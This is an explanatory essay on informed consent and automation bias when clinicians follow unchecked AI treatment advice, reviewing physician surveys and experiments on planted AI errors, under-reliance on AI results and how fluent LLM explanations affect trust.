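# Informed consent and human agency when clinicians follow unchecked AI treatment advice

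## How an AI recommendation reaches a patient

Physicians now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems questions they once took to a colleague or a textbook, including what treatment to give a patient. The answer usually consists of an AI recommendation for that patient, such as starting a drug, ordering a scan or waiting, and an explanation of the reasons. The explanation is most often well-written prose, but sometimes it is a marked image or a set of similar cases. A physician who checks neither part will follow the recommendation and may use the explanation's wording to describe the treatment to the patient.

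That description matters legally and ethically because treatment requires informed consent: a competent patient's voluntary agreement, given with an understanding of the treatment's material risks, benefits and alternatives. A risk is material if it would matter to a reasonable patient, or to this particular patient, in deciding. Patients get much of that understanding from their physicians. If the physician relied on an AI system that left out a side effect, the patient may decide without knowing about it. Human agency is the capacity to decide for one's own reasons, to decide otherwise, and to answer for the decision. Physician and patient can both lose some of it when neither has examined the reasons for the recommendation.

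### The kinds of system

The simplest systems are risk scores, which use a patient's record to estimate the probability of an event, and patient classifiers, which sort people into groups such as those with and without a disease. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports one that performed well and one that performed poorly. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, a classifier for diabetic eye disease correctly identified 87% of those with the disease and 91% of those without it, with no specialist rereading the images. A sepsis warning score already in use in hospitals reached an area under the curve of only 0.63 when researchers validated it externally. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the score would rank the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These systems return a number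 or a category with little or no supporting argument, and the physician has to work out what it means for treatment.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. It supplies an argument along with its recommendation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general LLMs. They are examples of what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls general-purpose AI, systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, of which medicine is only one. Their answers draw on patterns learned in training, though many versions now also search the web.

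A clinical retrieval tool searches a chosen set of journals and guidelines, and an LLM then writes an answer from the retrieved passages and what it learned in training. The best-known American example is OpenEvidence, which is free to verified clinicians and has agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the journals of the American Medical Association, among others. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 recent LLMs with four clinical retrieval tools on 100 cases adapted from primary-care physicians' real written requests for specialist advice. The retrieval tools had the lowest rates of potentially severe error, which suggests that retrieval helps. The researchers did not score the tools' citations, which are the part of an answer that a sceptical physician would want to use.

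Sánchez usefully distinguishes all of these systems from older instruments. A laboratory analyser supplies a potassium level for the clinician to interpret, whereas an AI system supplies the interpretation, completing a piece of reasoning that the physician would otherwise have done.

### How many physicians use them, and for what

Most physicians in the United States now use some form of AI at work. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and early February 2026, found that 72% of the physicians who answered the question on use had at least one named AI application in their practice. The headline figure of 81% adds the 9% who were unsure what their practice offers. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024, while 17% used assistive diagnosis. Treatment advice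 is not among the seven uses for which the association published figures, but the categories are loose, and a physician who asks for the standard of care for an illness is often asking what to prescribe. Doximity, a network for US physicians with its own AI tools, found that AI use among its members rose from 47% in spring 2025 to 63% the following winter, and literature search was again the top use. Its sample does not represent the profession as a whole.

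Smaller surveys cover treatment more directly. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) surveyed all 70 clinicians who care for inpatients on the hospital-medicine service of one large American teaching hospital. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI, and 31 (57% of respondents) used it to choose tests or treatments. Most said they did so less than a quarter of the time. In *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,005 British general practitioners (GPs) in January 2025. A quarter used generative AI in practice, and 61, about 6% of the whole sample, used it for treatment options. The Nuffield Trust's *AI: how can general practice make the best use of it?* reports that by that summer 28% of 2,108 GPs were using some form of AI in clinical practice.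 The gap between 6% and 57% may reflect differences in country, setting, date or question wording, and none of these surveys provides a good national figure for either country.

The choice of tool varies as much. In the American hospital, 28 of the 54 clinicians mainly used OpenEvidence and only four mainly used ChatGPT, whereas 71% of the British GPs who used generative AI had used ChatGPT. A British Society for Rheumatology survey, *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology*, found 66% using LLMs and 2% using AI-based clinical decision support systems. OpenEvidence markets itself only to American professionals, which probably explains part of the difference. The company estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*), but this figure deserves some caution because it comes from the seller.

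Worldwide, clinicians who use AI for work still use general tools more than clinical ones. The publisher Elsevier, which sells a clinical AI tool, surveyed more than 2,700 doctors and nurses for *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026). Just under half used AI for work. Of those users, 56% used general tools frequently or always, and 34% used clinical ones that often, up from 22% a year earlier. Doctors used the clinical tools mainly for clinical decisions and for second opinions on complex cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds*. These figures measure only use, and a physician who consults such a tool every day may also check every answer.

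### From the record to the signed consent

In this invented case, a 78-year-old seamstress has an illness that may return, and her physician asks an AI system what to give her. The system recommends a drug that lowers the number of patients who relapse within two years from 30 in 100 to 20 in 100. Of every 100 patients who take it, 4 develop lasting nerve damage in their hands, and its trial enrolled nobody over 75. The system's explanation includes the phrase "cuts relapse by a third" but omits the nerve damage and the lack of trial patients her age. The physician agrees with the recommendation, offers her the drug and passes on the explanation, and she signs the consent form.

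The claim about relapse is true, since a fall from 30 to 20 patients in 100 is a fall by a third. Of 100 patients who take the drug, ten avoid a relapse because of it, 20 relapse anyway, and 70 would have stayed well without it. The drug leaves two people with damaged hands for every five relapses it prevents. Both rates come from patients aged 75 or younger, so nobody knows how well they apply to her. The drug may still be the right choice, but she made that choice without knowing about the risk to her hands, the fact most relevant to her trade.

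Someone could have caught the error at several points. The first is when software reads the patient's file or the physician types a summary for the model. A detail missing from the input cannot shape the answer, and medical records seldom describe how a patient uses her hands during the day. Irrelevant details can also affect the answer. When Wu and colleagues changed details of their cases that should not have affected the advice, every model performed worse. A physician can guard against both problems by comparing the input with the patient in the room. In the seamstress's case, the input was good enough. It included her age, and the nerve damage is an effect of the drug, so her record did not need to mention it.

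Next, the model produces its answer. Developers can catch errors at this step in advance by testing the system on cases that specialists have already judged, and a retrieval tool may fetch the trial report that states the age limit. The physician sees only the finished paragraph. As Wu and colleagues put it, an incomplete answer that the reader trusts "looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

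The physician is best placed to find the gap, having the training to ask what else the drug does and access to the trial report and the official prescribing information. Whether they find it depends largely on what prompts them to look. Sánchez describes calibrated reliance, in which the clinician forms a view before consulting the system, treats the output as one piece of evidence and verifies any disagreement. This would probably catch a wrong drug, but it could easily miss the seamstress's problem, because a physician who had already settled on the same drug would find nothing in the answer to disagree with.

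When the physician talks to the patient, the AI's explanation becomes the physician's own account. The patient can ask what the drug might do to her hands, but she needs a reason to ask. Written material may omit the same information if AI produced it too. OpenEvidence can write patient handouts, and 16 of the 36 AI users whom Bagla and colleagues surveyed had AI produce education or counselling materials. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of physicians used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. A manufacturer's leaflet or a pharmacist who knows the drug would add facts from another source.

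The last step is for the patient to sign a consent form. If the AI's answer left out a side effect, the form can reveal the omission only if its list of risks comes from another source, such as the hospital's standard form for that drug. Otherwise the form records only that the patient agreed to what she was told, and she may not learn of the side effect until her fingers go numb.

Nerve damage and the age gap are cases of omitted information, where the explanation of a recommended treatment leaves out a side effect, alternative or uncertainty. An omitted action is a test, treatment or precaution that the system should have recommended but did not. For example, if the seamstress had needed an examination of the nerves in her hands before the first dose and the answer had not advised one, that would have been an omitted action. The two can overlap, because Wu and colleagues count an omission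 whenever an answer lacks an action that their specialists rated appropriate, and they include counselling among the actions. Still, an omitted action changes the care that the patient gets, while omitted information can change only what she knew when she agreed to it.

### What counts as checking the advice

Competent physicians may let an incomplete AI answer through because they lack time or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Good systems can make this bias worse, since a physician who has seen a hundred sound answers has little reason to suspect the next. Physicians also leave out good advice. In a randomised study within the same project, 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Access to AI improved their plans, but they omitted many of the assistant's appropriate recommendations, and their plans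 would have scored higher with those included. Teaching physicians to distrust all AI advice would lead them to omit even more.

The seamstress's physician did not independently verify the recommendation, which would have meant testing it against evidence that did not come from the AI system. Reading the system's explanation, however carefully, is not independent verification. It can expose a contradiction or a claim the physician knows to be false, but it rarely reveals omissions. Rereading the sentence about relapse, for example, would not tell the physician about the nerve damage. Citations help if someone opens them. Looking up adverse effects in the trial report is independent verification because the report exists apart from the system, but reading the system's summary of the report is not. Even when the physician reads the report itself, the system has selected which trial to cite.

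Asking the same system again is sometimes worthwhile. A direct question about side effects might well bring out the nerve damage that the first answer omitted, and the physician could then look it up. But the second answer comes from the same source, so it needs confirming as much as the first did, and a gap in the training data or the library will tend to recur. Physicians who used the assistant in the randomised study averaged 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and the number of messages did not predict the quality of their plans. When the researchers had AI models review one another's answers, teams that combined models from different companies did better than a single provider's models reviewing their own work. This suggests that different systems make partly different mistakes. Asking a second company's model is therefore a better check than asking the first one again, though both may have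 been trained on the same incomplete article.

A signature or a click on "accept" establishes who takes responsibility for an order, but it looks the same whether the clinician spent twenty minutes with the trial report or two seconds with the AI's answer. Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect physicians to review every output and answer for it, even though physicians' working days leave little room for either. An auditor who opened the seamstress's file would find a signed order and a signed consent form, but could not tell from them whether anyone had looked up the drug.

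## How often physicians follow wrong AI advice

Medical records cannot show how often physicians follow wrong advice, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors. They give physicians images or short written cases, attach advice that they know is wrong for some of them, and count the wrong answers. The share of wrong answers varies widely between experiments. Most of these experiments test only diagnosis, which limits what they can show about consent. Patients consent to a treatment, and a physician who has accepted a wrong diagnosis may still notice the mistake when choosing the drug.

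### Planted errors in diagnosis

An early experiment with mammograms produced some of the worst results. Dratsch and colleagues, whose figures Sánchez reports, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. Very experienced readers did better, falling from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

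Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when an LLM's answer and the argument for it are both wrong, in a randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult advice from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, as well as the usual reference sources. The researchers gave 22 physicians sound advice on all six cases and gave the other 22 advice with deliberate errors in three of them.

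*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors in a vignette about a 55-year-old woman who had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that grew worse through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerve and muscle. The altered advice instead named amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, that was not in the case file. A physician could have caught the error just by comparing the advice with the file.

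Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given sound advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice, a gap of 11.6 percentage points that widened to 14.0 after statistical adjustment. The preprint also reports that participants' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Scores also varied more in the flawed-advice group, as one would expect if some answers were much worse and others hardly affected.

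These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong answer, because the model's advice contained an error in only three of that group's six cases and physicians didn't have to consult it. About 70% in each group did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. If the whole adjusted loss fell on the three flawed cases, and every case counted equally, the loss on those three would have averaged about 28 points.

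The trial had no group working without AI, however, so the 14-point difference only compares physicians given good advice with physicians given partly bad advice. It does not show that flawed advice made physicians do worse than they would have done alone. A larger American study made that comparison. Bihorac reports that Jabbour and colleagues, in 2023, had 457 clinicians in 13 states assess cases of acute respiratory failure, and that systematically biased AI predictions lowered their diagnostic accuracy to 11.3 points below their own unaided baseline. Bihorac also points out that everyone in the Pakistani trial took the training course, so the trial cannot show how much it helped. Twenty hours of training did not stop flawed advice from misleading physicians, but untrained physicians might have done worse.

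### Wrong labels and the choice of treatment

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments with physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform. After exclusions, the first had 105 physicians and the second had 118. Each physician imagined treating an invented illness, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development, and saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive", meaning less likely to benefit from it. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

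The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The drug's effectiveness in this task is the difference between those rates, because 20% would have recovered anyway, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| Drug and AI label | Share of patients treated | Mean effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
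|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, highly sensitive | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, lowly sensitive | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, highly sensitive | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, lowly sensitive | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

With the working drug, the physicians withheld a useful treatment from nearly half of the patients whom the AI had marked as poor candidates. Their average rating of the drug was almost exactly right for those patients but too high for the "highly sensitive" group, and the way they used the drug helps to explain why. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, only because more of the "highly sensitive" group received the drug. A physician who noticed only this difference would take it as support for the label. Comparing the treated patients in the two groups exposes the error,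 because they recovered equally often. Judging the size of the drug's effect also requires untreated patients, and the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

The physicians' judgments in the second experiment are harder to excuse. Recovery did not depend on treatment, so the "highly sensitive" group did no better overall. The average physician left about 19 of the "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. Yet the physicians rated the useless drug at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other. Those who gave it more often also tended to rate it more highly. Vinas and colleagues suspect that when physicians treat most patients and many recover, they mistakenly credit the drug.

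In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitude towards AI nor their rating of this system's reliability detectably influenced how they gave the drug, although the researchers had expected both to matter. On this evidence, a hospital could not rely on its sceptics to catch wrong labels.

Vinas and colleagues themselves offer a more charitable reading. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody told them how the AI worked or whether it had been validated. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so following the AI's label for the first few patients was sensible. This defence works better for the treatment decisions than for the ratings, because by the time the physicians were asked what the drug did, each had seen 60 outcomes from which they could have worked out the answer.

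The AI gave only a label, so the experiments show that physicians can follow a wrong classification even when the AI offers no argument for it. They cannot show how much an argument would add, but experiments in dermatology have tested this more directly.

### Whether it matters that the advice came from AI

In a reply to Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information misleads people, so the trial's lower scores need not reflect anything special about automation. If a human colleague had suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and mentioned an electromyogram, some physicians would presumably have believed it. Showing automation bias in the strict sense requires another group of physicians who receive the same errors attributed to a human, and the trial had no such group.

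Vinas and colleagues also lacked a non-AI comparison, since every physician in both experiments saw labels attributed to AI. The nearest comparison is the team's earlier study with anonymous internet users, which used much the same task but did not present the classification as AI-based. Those participants also followed the false labels and misjudged the treatment. Because the two studies also differ in their participants, they cannot settle whether the AI attribution matters, but they give no sign that it was needed to produce the effect.

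*Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* reports a study in which physicians diagnosed chest X-rays after receiving advice that was sometimes inaccurate. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 specialists in internal or emergency medicine, who had less experience of reading X-rays. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told physicians that it came either from an AI model or from a human expert. After inaccurate advice, 27% of the radiologists and 41% of the other specialists gave a wrong diagnosis, though some of them would have been wrong without any advice. Radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but inaccurate advice lowered physicians' accuracy whichever source they believed it had.

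*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a more recent randomised study, published in October, with consistent findings. Internal-medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they thought it had. Consultation advice, which one doctor sends another about a particular patient, is close to what a physician asks of an LLM. The similar adoption rates suggest that the stated source made little difference to how physicians used the advice, but they do not mean that physicians accepted errors.

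The objection is therefore largely right about the diagnostic experiments, and this mainly affects the choice of remedy. If physicians trusted machines too much and people about the right amount, a reminder that the adviser is a machine might be enough. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of one such prompt, meant to match physicians' scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. If wrong advice misleads physicians whatever its source, they need to check its content, and may need to check a colleague's advice the same way. A patient who takes the wrong drug is equally badly off whether a colleague or an AI recommended it, but one AI system may give the same wrong answer to thousands of physicians, while a colleague advises one at a time.

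### Physicians who discount AI advice

Some physicians give AI less weight than it deserves. The best evidence concerns an ordinary treatment decision, whether to prescribe an antibiotic for a suspected urinary tract infection. The laboratory culture that confirms an infection takes two to four days, and the physician has to decide before then. At the end of 2025, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026, *AI Adoption by Human Experts*) surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians from about a fifth of the country's clinics. In each of six vignettes, the physician estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then did both again after receiving a test result.

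About half of the physicians received a result from a leukocyte dipstick, a familiar urine test. The rest received a prediction from a hypothetical AI tool, which the researchers asked them to assume was clinically approved. The researchers gave both a sensitivity of 80%, meaning a positive result in 80 of 100 infected patients, and a specificity of 60%, meaning a negative result in 60 of 100 uninfected patients. A physician who believed those figures should have responded to both in the same way.

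The physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average after seeing a dipstick result, and by 7.6 points (41%) less after seeing an AI result. Much of the difference came from physicians who ignored the AI result. About 34% of those who saw it changed their estimate by less than three points in most of their vignettes, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick result.

Even the physicians who took the AI tool seriously gave its negative results too little weight, which accounts for the rest of the difference. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the correct size of each revision. Suppose a physician thinks infection and no infection equally likely. A positive result doubles the odds of infection and should raise the estimate from 50% to 67%. A negative result is more informative, dividing the odds by three, and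 should lower the estimate to 25%. The weights that Huang and colleagues estimated imply that, from the same starting point, physicians given a dipstick result would move to about 68% or 23%, close to the correct answers. Physicians given the AI result would move to about 65% after a positive result, which is also close, but only to about 35% after a negative one.

In this study, distrust of the AI led to more treatment. After a negative AI result, physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic than after a negative dipstick. They also prescribed 31% more often, although the evidence for this is weaker. After positive results, the source of the result made no significant difference. Because the patients were hypothetical, the researchers did not define which prescriptions were correct, but antibiotics do not help a patient without a bacterial infection.

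Physicians who ignored the tool often wrote that they distrusted it, or AI in general, or could not see how it reached its result. None mentioned liability, possibly because malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark. Some of their distrust was reasonable, because a physician told how accurate an unfamiliar tool is may suspect that it will do worse in her own clinic. The 41% figure includes decisions based on that suspicion as errors.

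A second part of the survey found almost the opposite mistake. The physicians now saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. The researchers told half of them that the AI had already used the dipstick in its prediction. The dipstick gave these physicians no new information, yet they changed their estimates about as much as those who had two separate pieces of evidence. In comparable low-risk cases, prescribing almost doubled when a positive dipstick accompanied a positive AI result that already included it. A physician who checks an AI recommendation against something the AI has already used can make the same mistake, counting that evidence twice and feeling reassured by it.

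The Danish physicians behaved so differently from those in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues that a single tendency to trust or distrust AI is unlikely to explain both. The Danes knew the disease, had the patient's symptoms and wrote down an estimate before the AI result arrived. The physicians treating Lyndsay syndrome had no relevant knowledge and saw the label first. Physicians probably rely on AI most where they know least, which is also where they are least able to notice an error. But no experiment has compared the two situations directly, and the tasks differ in other ways.

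Physicians also fail to use good AI advice when making diagnoses. UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, half using ChatGPT Plus and half using conventional sources. Median accuracy was 76.3% with ChatGPT Plus and 73.7% without it. ChatGPT alone scored over 92%, so the physicians who had it must have missed or rejected much of what it could offer, though the researchers' skilled prompting may explain part of the gap. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' physicians left many of their assistant's appropriate recommendations out of their treatment plans.

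Following an AI's advice usually helps when the AI is usually right. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments of ear images in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases. They adopted its diagnosis in 395 of these and were correct in 379. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, they were correct in only 33. Across all 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. At most 13 of those 46 came from adopting a wrong AI diagnosis, because in the other 33 the clinician had first agreed with the AI and then switched to a different diagnosis. The same clinicians would have appeared too trusting in an experiment that planted errors in a third of the AI's answers.

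### From vignettes to patients

The number of patients affected depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often physicians follow it when it is. Experiments with planted errors measure only how often physicians follow wrong advice, because the researchers set the error rate. If physicians followed half of all wrong recommendations, a system that was wrong 30% of the time would mislead them in 15 of every 100 cases, and one that was wrong 2% of the time would mislead them in 1. The error rate can also affect how often physicians follow wrong advice, since a physician who sees an error in every third case may become suspicious.

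Vignettes also remove most of the cues that might alert a physician to wrong advice. A real patient can object, look too well for the diagnosis or fail to improve, and a nurse or pharmacist may query the order. But a participant with 75 minutes for six cases has more time for each than many clinics allow, and knows that somebody will score the answers. Nobody can say in advance whether these differences make physicians more or less likely to follow wrong advice in practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of LLM support have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, whereas a physician in a consultation is still gathering information when the advice arrives.

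Experiments on treatment have the same limits. The physicians in the Vinas experiments chose only whether to give one invented drug, and the Danish physicians decided about antibiotics for patients on a screen. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a more realistic design, although the outcomes were still simulated. Critical care physicians chose from a two-dimensional grid of treatments, and the researchers recorded whether they chose a treatment that the AI had mentioned, one next to it on the grid, or something else, then compared them with unaided physicians. Unlike a yes-or-no decision, this design can detect when advice moves a physician's choice closer to what the AI suggested without determining it.

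*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real care. To test whether specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared their clinical notes from consultations with and without it. An attempt to sort the notes into the two groups did little better than chance. The notes also did not differ significantly in any of five areas, including diagnosis, test ordering and treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

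The comparison of notes is good evidence against wholesale copying. If a physician had regularly copied the chatbot's plans, including ones she would not have chosen herself, her notes should have shown some trace of it. But the comparison could not detect copying where the chatbot proposed what the physician would have written anyway, and it would miss a few copied errors among many sound notes. To find those errors, an expert would have to judge each recommendation and then check what the physician did with the wrong ones, which was not part of the comparison.

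Electrocardiographs have long printed an automatic interpretation beside the tracing of the heart's rhythm, and errors in that interpretation can lead to wrong prescriptions. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease, cites a study of tracings that the software had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots, and drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding.

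## How a fluent explanation can replace the physician's check

When software misreads an electrocardiogram, it prints only a short label. An LLM also gives reasons in clear prose, and a physician who has read them may feel that there is nothing left to check. Psychologists have evidence for parts of this account, but mostly from people without medical training. The few experiments with clinicians are harder to interpret, and in one, explanations improved the clinicians' accuracy.

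### From easy reading to an unchecked answer

An unsure colleague tends to hesitate or write a vague note, which warns the reader. An LLM often gives no such warning, because its false answers can match its correct ones in tone and fluency (how easily someone reads and understands a text), as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

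Readers then take ease of reading as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against a white background. People judged the harder ones true about half the time, as if guessing, and the easier ones true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether the statements were true. Few people know where Osorno is, so the experiment shows how ease can affect judgment when readers have little other information, whereas a physician reading about a familiar drug has much more.

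A text that is easy to read can also make readers overestimate how well they understand its subject. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how each one worked. Their ratings fell once they had tried. A physician who reads an LLM's explanation never has to attempt their own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, suggest that an LLM's complete-sounding story gives readers an illusion of understanding, and that a phrase such as "irregular border" may lead someone to see an ambiguous mole's border as irregular. Their experiments did not test either conjecture separately.

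A reader who feels that she understands has less reason to look for contrary evidence. Physicians call the resulting error premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before verifying it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, offer a different reason why the search might stop. They argue that readers credit an LLM with a mind when it displays its answer as a series of reasoning steps, and that readers defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. A reader can then let the judgement of a trusted authority replace her own weighing of the evidence, when she should treat it as one more piece of evidence. On this view, a physician might defer even to a badly written answer if it came from a system with a strong reputation.

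Researchers have tested only parts of this sequence on clinicians. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. Neither experiment isolated the effect of fluency, which would require giving physicians the same reasons in smooth and clumsy prose and recording how many opened another source.

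### Why a convincing explanation may not be the real one

A plausible explanation convinces people, whereas a faithful one states what actually produced the recommendation. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that LLMs' explanations of their own answers are highly plausible but questionably faithful. An LLM generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, without access to a record of how it arrived at that answer. Developers also train LLMs to give coherent and helpful responses, which rewards a good reason whether or not it was the real one.

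In two of the experiments in this section, one model produced the answer and another explained it. In the dermatology study, an image classifier made the diagnosis and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it. Palod and colleagues had one model solve exam problems and another write arguments for its solutions. Participants rated 83.0% of those arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although the model that wrote them had played no part in solving the problems. They gave the same rating to only 56.5% of the first model's reasoning traces, the intermediate text it generated while working toward its answer. Traces do not reliably show how a model reached its answer either.

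One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to remove whatever it cites and see whether the answer changes. Suppose an AI system's explanation for recommending a drug is the patient's high risk of relapse. If someone deletes that risk from the record and the system still recommends the drug, the stated reason probably did not produce the recommendation. A changed answer would be weaker evidence that the stated reason did, because removing even a comma sometimes changes an LLM's answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore doubt that such tests, which researchers designed for simpler models, work well on LLMs.

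Even a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer. If a system relies on a guideline that experts have since withdrawn and cites it as the reason, the explanation is accurate but the advice is out of date. The physician can at least check the cited guideline. Omissions are harder to find. The seamstress's AI system recommended a drug because it "cuts relapse by a third", and that may have been the whole basis of the recommendation. If the nerve damage played no part in producing the answer, a faithful explanation would not mention it. More faithful explanations would help physicians find bad reasons, but they would not supply facts that the system did not use.

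### What explanations did to people without medical training

Before LLMs, developers of medical AI often explained a prediction by highlighting the relevant part of a scan, hoping that clinicians would notice when a faulty model relied on the wrong part. The 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and colleagues tested this hope. In that study, biased AI predictions made clinicians less accurate than they were unaided. Visual explanations did not eliminate the loss, as Bokov and colleagues report. The clinicians also lost accuracy when they were given no explanation, so fluent prose cannot have caused the loss.

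Xu and colleagues directly compared visual explanations with written ones in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The detailed figures here come from the preprint. Each participant saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, either alone or with one of three additions: a heat map of the regions that had influenced the model, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons from GPT-4V.

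In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of the photographs. Participants answered every case twice, and AI assistance raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, though this average combines large gains with large losses.

| Help that participants received | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
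|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

LLM text produced both the largest gain and the largest loss, as one would expect if it made people agree with the AI more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published article from the lead author's department, puts the gain at about 13% and the loss at about 21%. The loss was larger than with a bare diagnosis, and the difference was statistically significant, though only just (p = 0.035).

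The quality of the AI's explanations mattered less than it should have. Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants who read LLM text were more accurate than those who saw heat maps (by 11.7 points) or similar images (by 9.2 points). There were only two possible answers, so being right when the AI was right meant agreeing with it. Participants were therefore accepting the AI's answer because of poor explanations. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's report on the article, that participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

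One image showed an irregular but benign mole that the classifier had labeled melanoma. GPT-4V matched the mole to the usual warning signs and wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". It rarely invented a feature. More often, it cited a criterion that the image only partly met, a claim that someone without training would struggle to dispute.

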